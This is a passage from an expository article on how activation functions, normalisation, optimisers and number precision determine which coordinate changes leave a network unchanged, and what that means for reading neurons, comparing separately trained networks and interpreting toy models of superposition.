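# How Number Systems, Activation Functions and Precision Shape What Interpretability Tools Find in Neural Networks

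## When do a network's coordinates mean anything?

A neural network is a function that alternates between linear maps and activation functions. Each linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned numbers (the weights) and usually adds a learned vector (the bias). The activation function then changes the result nonlinearly, in most networks one entry at a time. For example, ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. A linear map and the activation function that follows it form a layer, and the vector a layer produces for an input is its representation of that input. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what trained networks compute, spend much of their time trying to interpret these vectors.

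Interpretability researchers hope to find features in a network's activations, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or the gender of a word. Much of the field assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) spells out this assumption. Under it, an input whose features have values f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, … is represented by the vector f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …. The values may depend on the input in complicated ways, but the vector must be a linear function of the values.

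A layer with a thousand entries has infinitely many directions, and the network comes with no list of the ones that matter. The easiest ones to check are the coordinate axes. These form a basis, a set of directions, one per dimension, whose multiples can be added to make any vector in the layer. Where an activation function acts entry by entry, researchers call each entry a neuron, so "neuron 17 detects dog snouts" is a claim about one axis. Some of these claims are well supported. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a handful of curve-detecting neurons in vision models, for which Cammarata and co-workers assembled seven lines of evidence over two papers.

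Still, the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) gives the example of two language models that compute exactly the same function, although coordinate 17 of one is minus coordinate 203 of the other. To interpret coordinate 17, a researcher first needs to know which changes of coordinates leave the network's function unchanged.

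### The symmetry test

Take two linear maps with some operation σ between them:

y = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Write h for the vector W₁x + b₁ that goes into σ, and choose any invertible matrix M. Multiply W₁ and b₁ by M, so that h becomes Mh. Then put M⁻¹ in front of the next map, so that W₂ becomes W₂M⁻¹. The altered network computes W₂M⁻¹σ(Mh) + b₂. Whatever W₂ happens to be, this agrees with the original on every input exactly when

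σ(Mh) = Mσ(h) for all h.

If the equation holds, M is a layer symmetry. The two networks have different weights and internal values but produce the same output for every input. A finding that holds in only one network's coordinates is therefore a result of the choice of coordinates.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly looser test, which requires only that σ(Mh) = Bσ(h) for some invertible matrix B. The next layer then compensates by applying B⁻¹, which need not equal M⁻¹. If σ squares each entry, for instance, doubling h quadruples the output, so the next layer has to divide by four. For ReLU and tanh, B equals M, so the simpler test is enough.

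### What survives in each kind of layer

When there is no operation between two linear maps W₁ and W₂, inserting any invertible matrix M and its inverse between them leaves the result unchanged, because W₂M⁻¹MW₁ = W₂W₁. M can stretch and shear as well as rotate. The same freedom applies to the vectors that a language model looks up for each word, and to parts of the attention heads in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An attention head compares a "query" vector q with a "key" vector k by their inner product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that any invertible matrix can be applied to the queries if its inverse transpose is applied to the keys: (Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = q·k. The third entry of a query vector therefore means nothing by itself. Angles can change too. Two directions at 90 degrees in one version of a linear layer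 can be at 10 degrees in an equivalent version, so a tool that measures angles there relies on an inner product that the network doesn't determine.

Normalisation cuts the freedom down. It matters most for the residual stream, the running vector in a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observed that all this reading and adding goes through linear maps, and concluded that one could rotate the whole stream by rotating every matrix that touches it. Their analysis set normalisation aside. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, put it back in a form that preserves the argument, a root-mean-square normalisation with a single learned scale α:

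RMSNorm(h) = α h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d).

RMS(h) is the length of h divided by √d. A rotation or reflection R preserves lengths, so RMSNorm(Rh) = αRh/RMS(h) = R·RMSNorm(h). No other matrix M satisfies RMSNorm(Mh) = M·RMSNorm(h) for all h. The left side always has length α√d, while the right side has length α√d times ‖Mh‖/‖h‖, so M must preserve the length of every vector, which only rotations and reflections do. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) relies on this freedom to match up the internal coordinates of different transformers, and notes that a nonlinearity in the same place would only allow the coordinates to be reordered.

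In models in actual use, normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. A rotation that mixes two coordinates with different gains makes the matrix of gains non-diagonal, and the model's file format cannot store such a matrix. Sweeney proved that if every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one layer, the only transformations still allowed are permutations combined with sign flips, of which there are 2^d·d! in d dimensions. LayerNorm, an older scheme that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows only permutations, with or without a flip of all signs together. The condition on the gains seems to hold in practice. In five public models, Sweeney found ties within single layers, involving up to 345 coordinates, but no pair of coordinates was tied in every layer.

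The significance of this restriction is debatable, because it depends on how the model is written down. Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices leaves the function unchanged and allows all the rotations again. The restriction still matters to anyone who moves things between models coordinate by coordinate. Sweeney made a relabelled but functionally identical copy of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and transferred to it a small fine-tuning update that had reached 0.945 accuracy at classifying sentiment. The update scored 0.944 when transferred with the right order and signs, but only 0.523, no better than the model without the update, when the order was right and the signs were left out.

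ReLU gives a different list. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), so a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a satisfies

a·ReLU(w·x + b) = (a/α)·ReLU(αw·x + αb).

In a ReLU network, one can make a neuron ten times as active and its outgoing weights ten times as small without changing the network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this the positive-scaling symmetry. Scaling by a negative factor can change the output, because ReLU(−1) is 0, whereas −ReLU(1) is −1. Reordering the neurons along with their weights also preserves the output, since the next layer sums their contributions.

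Tanh also allows permutations, and it allows flipping the sign of any neuron because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). It allows no other rescaling. If tanh(λz) = μ·tanh(z) for all z, then μ = λ because tanh(z) is close to z near zero, and μ must be 1 or −1 because both tanh terms are close to 1 or −1 for large z.

Why can neither function tolerate any mixing of neurons? Godfrey and colleagues proved this for every entry-by-entry activation function that is not a straight line and has a derivative at all but finitely many points. Differentiate σ(Mh) = Bσ(h), looking at entry i of the output and entry j of the input:

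σ′((Mh)ᵢ) · mᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(hⱼ).

Suppose row i of M has two nonzero entries, mᵢⱼ and mᵢₖ. If we vary hₖ while holding hⱼ fixed, the right side is unchanged but the left side changes, because (Mh)ᵢ changes and σ′ is not constant. This is a contradiction, so each row of M has only one nonzero entry. Since M is invertible, these entries fall in different columns, so M permutes the axes and rescales each one.

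### A rotation that ReLU does not forgive

Two numbers are enough to see the problem. Take x = (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0).

ReLU maps x = (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate x by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes (√2, 0), which has no negative entry, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and rotating back gives (1, −1). If we rotate x clockwise instead, it becomes (0, −√2), which ReLU sets to (0, 0), and rotating back leaves that unchanged. The three choices of axes therefore give three different functions. Swapping the two coordinates, however, doesn't change the result. The swap turns x into (−1, 1), ReLU maps that to (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0) again.

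The later layers of a trained network cannot easily compensate for such a rotation. Godfrey and colleagues took a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and multiplied one layer's weights by a matrix M just before the ReLU. They then froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much more accuracy when M was a random rotation than when it was a random permutation with positive rescalings.

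The problem comes from applying the nonlinearity along axes, which is avoidable. An activation function that rescales the whole vector according to its length, σ(h) = g(‖h‖)h, commutes with every rotation, for the same reason as single-scale normalisation. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, takes this to mean that individual neurons are a by-product of the designer's choice of symmetry. In such a network, an analyst can rotate the coordinates on both sides of a weight matrix to make the matrix diagonal, so that each neuron connects to exactly one other, without changing the output. A wiring diagram of the network therefore depends on the analyst's choice of coordinates as well as on the network itself.

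| Operation between the linear maps | Changes of coordinates that survive | What a reading of the layer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | No axes, lengths or angles |
| RMS normalisation, single scale | Rotations and reflections | Lengths and angles, no axes |
| RMS normalisation, distinct gains, as stored | Permutations and sign flips | Axes, without order or sign |
| ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings | Axes and their positive side, without order or scale |
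| Tanh | Permutations and sign flips | Axes and scale, without order or sign |
| Rescaling by length | Rotations and reflections | Lengths and angles, no axes |

The last column has some awkward consequences. A list of the ten most active neurons in a ReLU layer depends on scales that the function does not determine, and so does any statement that one neuron fires harder than another, unless the analyst normalises them first. In a tanh layer it is the words "positive" and "negative" that carry no weight. (In a network with complex-valued weights, an activation function that rescales each entry by a factor depending only on its magnitude lets one turn the entry's phase, its angle, by any amount; tanh does not.)

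The table is nearly complete for tanh networks. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports Sussmann's 1992 result that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons compute the same function, they differ only by permutations and sign flips. ReLU networks can have other symmetries, called hidden symmetries. For example, a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 0 outputs 0 whether its bias is 0 or −1, and no rescaling turns one bias into the other. The survey also covers experiments by Grigsby and co-workers, in which the chance of a network having no hidden symmetries rose with layer width and fell with depth.

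Another loophole is probably more important for real data. The test requires agreement on every possible input, but a data set contains only some of them. If several ReLU neurons receive positive inputs on every example in the data, ReLU leaves those inputs unchanged, so that part of the layer behaves like a linear one. Checking only those examples would then miss small mixings among the neurons.

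### Privileged bases and canonical bases

Interpretability researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis when the architecture or training process treats some set of directions differently from the rest. The neurons of a ReLU layer form such a basis, and a theorem by Godfrey and colleagues makes this precise. ReLU's symmetries map the positive halves of the coordinate axes onto one another, and any finite set of rays that all of these symmetries preserve must lie along the axes. The neuron directions can therefore be identified from the symmetries alone.

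The theorem identifies the axes along which ReLU acts, but the features may point in other directions. It does not establish a canonical basis, which would be a much stronger result. A canonical basis is a single set of directions, fixed by the network itself, that every correct analysis would find, up to order and scale.

Training should push at least some features towards the axes, because it favours networks that keep useful information and ReLU can destroy part of a feature that lies off the axes. In the 45-degree example, ReLU zeroed the second entry of a feature along (1, −1), but it would have left a feature along the first axis unchanged. Elhage and colleagues make this argument in *Softmax Linear Units* and add that other pressures can outweigh this one. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a privileged basis as necessary for it to make sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable,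 but not as a guarantee that it is.

A network's coordinates often lack a single meaning because many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. *Softmax Linear Units* describes one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature. Polysemantic neurons have at least two possible causes, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

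The milder cause is that the features are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because they are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a basis in which each feature has its own axis.

The other cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. For example, a layer might consist of a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative. If only the first feature is active, ReLU(h) returns its value, and if only the second is, ReLU(−h) does. If both are active, they partly or completely cancel and the network loses information. This loss outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature if the two often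 occur together, but not if they are rarely active. According to Shi and colleagues, as the features grow sparser, a ReLU readout recovers almost all of the variation in both, while the best linear readout still misses half. In their survey, they count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a specified kind of readout can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. A basis has exactly one member per dimension, so no basis can give every feature its own axis, and the layer cannot have a canonical basis in the literal sense. At best, it could have a canonical list of directions longer than any basis. This limit applies even to ReLU layers, which have a privileged basis.

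Researchers have found meaningful directions in word vectors, which have no privileged basis, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". A layer without a privileged basis can therefore still be interpreted, but the evidence that a direction is meaningful has to come from something other than the coordinate axes.

### Where a preference for axes can enter

The function the network computes is one source of such a preference, and the only one the symmetry test can detect. The test compares finished networks, so it cannot predict which of many equivalent networks training will produce.

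Training can favour certain axes even when the network's function does not. Adam, a standard optimiser, divides the update for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, this keeps only the sign of each gradient. Ignoring the step size and the minus sign, a gradient of (3, 1) gives the step (1, 1). If the weight space is rotated anticlockwise by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes roughly (1.41, 2.83). Adam's step is again (1, 1), but rotating it back gives roughly (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the original step. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in both cases.

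The Adam optimizer is the leading explanation for why the residual stream has outlier channels, coordinates with values many times larger than the others, even though in theory it has no preferred axes, or privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues tentatively identified Adam as the cause after ruling out other candidates in a 200-million-parameter model. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then reported that the privileged basis disappeared from a 12-million-parameter model when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. Training can also influence the scale of each neuron in a ReLU layer, which the activation function leaves undetermined, because weight decay penalizes large weights and so favors some scales over others.

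The third source is the number format, because computers round each coordinate separately. Rounding (1, −1) to whole numbers leaves it unchanged. But if we first rotate it by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), round to (1, 0), and rotate back, we get about (0.71, −0.71), which is nearly a third shorter than the original vector. The effect is far smaller at the precision usually used in training. When Elhage and colleagues applied random rotations to the weights of a trained model with single-scale normalisation, its test loss of about 3.02 nats changed by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The direction of the axes matters more when the grid is coarser, and whole numbers form a much coarser grid than 16- or 32-bit floating point.

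## Rotating the neurons of image classifiers

ReLU treats a layer's neuron axes differently from other directions, but training does not necessarily make them correspond to anything recognisable. Researchers have studied this mainly in image classifiers, by comparing the axes with random directions. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two claims that such comparisons can support, either of which could be true without the other. The content claim is that single neurons respond to things people can name, such as dogs or brick walls, more often than random directions do. The convergence claim is that separately trained networks end up with the same neurons.

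### Do random directions look as meaningful as neurons?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the claim about content by inspecting images. Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. If φ(x) is the layer's representation of image x and eᵢ is the i-th axis, these are the images with the largest φ(x)·eᵢ. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked at the images with the largest φ(x)·v. They used images held out from training and tested both a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and AlexNet, an early deep classifier of photographs. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron, so the team concluded that the neuron axes were no better than a random basis for inspecting the layer.

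The paper did not score this comparison. For one random direction in the MNIST network, the row of selected images contained only 2s, which the paper describes as sensitivity to a loop at the lower left. Because MNIST has only ten kinds of digit, a row like this is easy to find and describe.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's impression with a count. They assembled a dataset with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, so its output is a map. For each neuron, they chose a threshold that the map exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset, and compared the region above the threshold with the labelled region for each concept:

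IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one), summed over the dataset.

They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if this "intersection over union" was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal area only need to share about 8% of their area to reach it. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

Bau and colleagues then took the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes and multiplied their outputs by a random rotation Q. The rotated layer had 80% fewer detectors than the original. If most directions corresponded to concepts, it would have had about as many. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1, and the number of detectors fell as α rose. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations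 via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples suggests why the two tests disagreed. After rotation, the best direction for detecting heads still had top images that looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. A random direction in 256 dimensions gives each neuron a weight of around 1/16. Suppose a head neuron outputs 160 on a few striking portraits and 16 on an ordinary head, while the other 255 neurons together typically shift the rotated coordinate up or down by about 2. The portraits add 10 to the coordinate and rank at the top, while an ordinary head adds 1, which is lost in the noise. Szegedy and colleagues looked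 only at the top-ranked images, but everything the direction misses or wrongly includes would also lower IoU.

Although the number of detectors fell by 80%, the rotated axes may carry much more than a fifth of the original information about concepts, because a small drop in IoU can push a neuron below the threshold and ten directions that all detect sky count as one detector. The test also misses any concept that is not in the dataset. It is still good evidence that nameable concepts align better with the neuron axes than with random ones in these networks. But Bau and colleagues compared the neuron axes only with random ones, so the test doesn't show that they are the best basis available.

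Newer image models may have more interpretable neurons. Cammarata's informal 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier, were easy to interpret. It reports that 99–100% are after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons. But a high percentage doesn't by itself show that the neuron axes are special, since Szegedy and colleagues found random directions easy to interpret too. Testing whether they are special would require rotating the neurons and counting again how many are easy to interpret.

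### Rotating before or after ReLU

In the experiments so far, the rotation affects only the numbers the analyst reads, and the next layer could undo it exactly by applying its inverse. Zhou and colleagues tested whether training can find such a correction. They froze AlexNet up to its last pooling step, which comes after ReLU, rotated the output at random, and retrained the three layers above from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A network can therefore classify about as well from a representation whose axes are much harder to interpret.

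Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the representation at an earlier point, just before the activation function, where later layers can't generally undo the rotation. They started with a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained all the others, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Accuracy fell substantially, and the drop grew with depth. Error increased about as much as when the same layers were left at random, untrained weights. Rotating only one layer also reduced accuracy significantly, consistent with the experiment by Godfrey and colleagues on a five-layer classifier.

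So training fits a layer's weights to the directions along which its activation function acts. But Brown and colleagues rotated the weights after training had fitted them to one set of axes. A network trained from a different starting point might align different features with its axes and classify just as well.

### Do separately trained networks share their axes?

Zhou and colleagues also trained AlexNet from several random starting points and got similar numbers of detectors each time, but similar totals do not show that the neurons are the same. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared networks directly and found that only some features appeared reliably in several of them. Groups of neurons in different networks often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace, but with different basis vectors.

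*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) describes two extreme possibilities for separately trained networks. They might learn similar neurons, which the paper calls the convergent basis hypothesis, or similar subspaces whose axes are rotated arbitrarily relative to one another, which it calls the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Popular measures of similarity between representations can't distinguish the two, because rotating one network's representation doesn't change the score.

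Any test of convergence has to ignore the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Brown and colleagues used permutation correlation. If Xᵢ and Yⱼ are the activations of neurons i and j in two networks over the same images, it is

max over permutations p of Σᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, Y_p(i)).

With standardised activations, dividing this by the number of neurons gives the average correlation between matched pairs, which is 1 if the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Brown and colleagues measured it for pairs of networks with a standard image architecture, ResNet-20, at up to 32 times the usual width. The average correlation hardly changed with width and stayed far below 1. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

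This undercut a conclusion drawn from earlier work on merging networks. Researchers had reordered the neurons of one wide network to match another and averaged the two sets of weights. The merged network's error on CIFAR-10 rose by less than 2 percentage points, which suggested that wide networks are nearly the same except for the order of their neurons. Brown and colleagues found that averaging also increased the error less in wider networks when they skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights, which would make them easier to merge whether or not their neurons match.

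The axes of two networks matched much more closely when the first two blocks of one were copied into the other and frozen before the rest was trained from a new random start. This worked for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. It suggests that the axes of later layers depend partly on which solution training reaches in the early layers, and that several such solutions work.

Khosla and Williams wanted a measure that could also compare networks of different sizes. Let xᵢ and yⱼ be the neurons' responses over a set of images, with mean zero and length one, so that xᵢ·yⱼ is their correlation. Their soft-matching score is

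max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ,

where P is a table of non-negative weights. Each of the Nₓ neurons in the first network has a total weight of 1/Nₓ to divide among partners, and each of the N_y neurons in the second has 1/N_y. The related soft-matching distance uses the same weights but minimises squared distances between responses.

The fixed totals prevent a large network from perfectly matching every smaller network whose neurons it contains. Suppose networks A and B have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network C contains copies of all six. Pairing each neuron in A or B with its best match in C gives both networks a perfect score. But the soft-matching score between C and either one is 0.5, because half of C's neurons have no counterpart in the smaller network.

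Khosla and Williams applied partial rotations Q^α to one network's activations and compared the result with another network's activations. For two ResNet-20 networks with different random starts, the similarity score was highest with the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. They saw the same pattern across architectures (ResNet-20 and VGG16) and across training datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They took this as support for the convergent basis hypothesis but noted that the axes were clearly not identical.

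### Two baselines for one measurement

These results are compatible because the studies compare trained networks with different baselines. When two networks have the same number of neurons, the best soft matching is one-to-one, so the score is the average correlation of the matched pairs. Permutation correlation measures the same thing once the activations have been standardised. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with a perfect match and with untrained networks, whereas Khosla and Williams used a rotated copy of the same network. Both findings would hold if, say, the average correlation were 0.4 for two trained networks, 0.2 after a random rotation and 0.5 for two untrained networks.

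The comparison with untrained networks is the hardest to interpret. Neurons with random weights may all vary with a few coarse properties of an image, such as brightness. If so, almost any two would correlate, and rotation would make little difference. A high correlation between untrained networks would therefore not be evidence of shared axes. The drop in correlation after rotation is a better measure because it excludes similarity that does not depend on the axes.

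De Varda and colleagues tracked this drop during training in language models rather than image classifiers. They compared pairs of networks, at five sizes, that differed only in their random seeds. Before training, rotation reduced the correlation by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. After training, the average reduction was 0.014. Training therefore made the axes slightly more alike in these models.

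De Varda and colleagues also estimated an upper limit by searching for the rotation that gives the best match. Across 12 language models, the original axes matched better than random rotations but much worse than the best rotation. They contrast this with work by Khosla and others on image networks and sensory areas of the brain, where the original axes came much closer to the upper limit. For image classifiers, the evidence thus supports a privileged basis that separately trained networks partly share, but not a canonical one.

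### Comparing neurons with brain recordings

Researchers often compare a network with the brain by predicting each brain measurement from a weighted sum of the network's neurons. Rotating the neurons barely affects these predictions, because the weights can adjust. Khosla and Williams compared this linear prediction method with soft matching on functional MRI recordings from four people who each saw the same 1,000 images three times. Linear prediction ranked two convolutional networks and two vision transformers similarly in all three visual pathways. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks fit the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the transformers did, and all four models fit that pathway better than the other two.

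According to the paper, these differences agree with what neuroscientists would expect. That makes the measure more plausible but doesn't directly test whether the axes matter. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) addressed this more directly and found consistent axes between people, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. With functional MRI, however, an axis is a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. Agreement between voxels can show that similarly tuned neurons cluster together, but not that individual neurons match.

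### Why separate networks might agree

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that under certain conditions two ReLU networks must share their axes. Suppose that the inputs to ReLU in network B are an invertible linear function of those in network A, plus a constant, and that the same holds one layer later. Let zⱼ be the input to one of A's neurons. When zⱼ crosses zero, ReLU switches that neuron on or off, which puts a kink in the next layer's values. An invertible linear map can't remove a kink, so B's next layer must have a kink in the same place. Only a neuron in B whose input crosses zero there can produce it. That neuron's input is a linear function of A's ReLU inputs plus a constant, and it is zero wherever zⱼ is, so it must be a multiple of zⱼ.

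The argument covers only neurons that the data switches on and off and that affect the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi therefore relate the number of shared axes to the task's difficulty. If every network with the given architecture needs at least m such neurons in a layer of width d to reach a certain loss, then at least a fraction m/d of the axes must match. If a task needs only 64 neurons in a layer of 2,048, the theorem guarantees a match for about 3% of the axes. This is compatible with the poor matches that Brown and colleagues found in very wide networks. Real networks also agree only approximately up to a linear map, and Yamins and Nayebi prove weaker versions of the result for that case. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) takes a related approach and gives conditions under which optimal networks for a task must have the same single-neuron responses.

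In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared axes help performance. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised soft-matching similarity to a layer of a reference network. At every layer, the networks rewarded for similarity were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as evidence that certain axes help a network that has nonlinear activation functions. But a network can lower its soft-matching score either by rotating its axes or by representing different information, and either change could reduce its accuracy. A further experiment could separate the two by penalising matching axes while rewarding similarity on a measure that ignores rotation.

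## A small ReLU network that stores more features than neurons

Nobody has a list of the true features of an image classifier, so it is hard to tell whether an analyst has found the right directions in one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues got around this by building the features into the data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number counts as one feature. It is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

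h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The network uses the transpose, Wᵀ, to recover the features from that layer. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The only ReLU is on the output, so the hidden layer is linear.

Without that ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, it does much the same when every feature is always active, but as the features become sparser, it stores more than m of them in superposition.

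### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features, two hidden dimensions and each feature active 5% of the time, the best solution that Elhage and colleagues found was a regular pentagon. Each feature direction points to one corner, so neighbours are 72 degrees apart. Suppose the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Then

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

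The output ReLU removes the two negative errors. A bias of −0.31 removes the two positive ones but also cuts feature 1 to 0.69. Lengthening every direction by a factor of 1.2 and setting the bias to −0.45 gives the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but when feature 1 is 0.5, the network returns only about 0.28. Training produces a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and directions a little longer than 1.

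Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each feature gets by its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1/2.5, or two fifths of a dimension per feature. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, many features had values close to simple fractions, such as 1/2 for pairs pointing in opposite directions, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra.

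Later work supports the basic finding that such a network can store extra features and recover them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves that, with suitable weights and biases, ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is nonzero for exactly the features that are active. The proof covers random sets of active features and, under stricter conditions, the worst possible set. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial superposition, where the network still omits some features, from full representation, where it keeps them all.

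The shapes are less robust. Elhage and colleagues suspected from the start that the neat polygons were partly a quirk of their model. A group at Redwood Research replicated the work and found that the boundary between storing and dropping a feature looked quite different with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), from the same group, studied a version with quadratic activations. According to Shi and colleagues, this version tends to put features into one large overlapping block instead of small polygons. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found clusters and rings when the features were correlated.

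### The pentagon can sit at any angle

Now rotate every feature direction by the same rotation R, so that W becomes RW. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW.

The output depends on W only through WᵀW, so a rotated or reflected network computes exactly the same function. This assumes that the weights can take any value. If they had to be −1, 0 or 1, most rotated copies would be impossible to store. Elhage and colleagues had to rotate their trained pentagons to the same orientation before plotting them together.

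An analyst who reads single coordinates would therefore reach different conclusions about identical networks. Here is how strongly the first hidden coordinate responds to each feature when the pentagon has feature 1 on the first axis, and again after a rotation of 90 degrees:

| Angle of the pentagon | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
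| 90° | 0.00 | −0.95 | −0.59 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The first network seems to have a "feature 1 neuron". In the second, the same coordinate does not respond to feature 1 and responds most positively to feature 5. The lengths of the features and the angles between them are the same in both networks, which is why Elhage and colleagues plotted WᵀW rather than W.

Even the angles are fixed only because the network uses the same matrix to map inputs into the hidden layer and, transposed, to map them back out. With a separate output matrix, the hidden layer would have the same freedom as any other linear layer, and one could squash the pentagon into an irregular shape without changing the output.

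The five features are interchangeable, so they can also go around the pentagon's corners in any order. This gives 12 arrangements that no rotation or reflection turns into one another, all with the same loss. For example, one network could place the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. No two features that are neighbours in the first network are neighbours in the second.

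This is a problem for similarity measures that ignore rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) shows that standard measures depend on how networks arrange their features (WᵀW) as well as which features they contain. The two pentagons are an extreme case. Both networks store the same five features equally well, but if the features are independent and equally variable, linear centred kernel alignment, one of the most common measures, gives a similarity of zero. This is because every hidden coordinate of one network is uncorrelated with every hidden coordinate of the other.

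Trained networks do differ in this way. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained pairs of toy models on 64 features from different random starts. Although the two models in a pair shared many features, almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other model. Rotation alone could explain such low correlations in a linear hidden layer. The models matched much better when compared using directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a representation from a few entries of a long list of learned directions. With 32 neurons, where both models stored nearly all 64 features, the match was close to perfect.

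Real features are not interchangeable, so their arrangement may depend less on chance. In the toy model, features that often occur together tend to be at right angles, and features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore have more of their arrangement in common than two pentagons do.

### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

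Elhage and colleagues next gave the hidden layer its own ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

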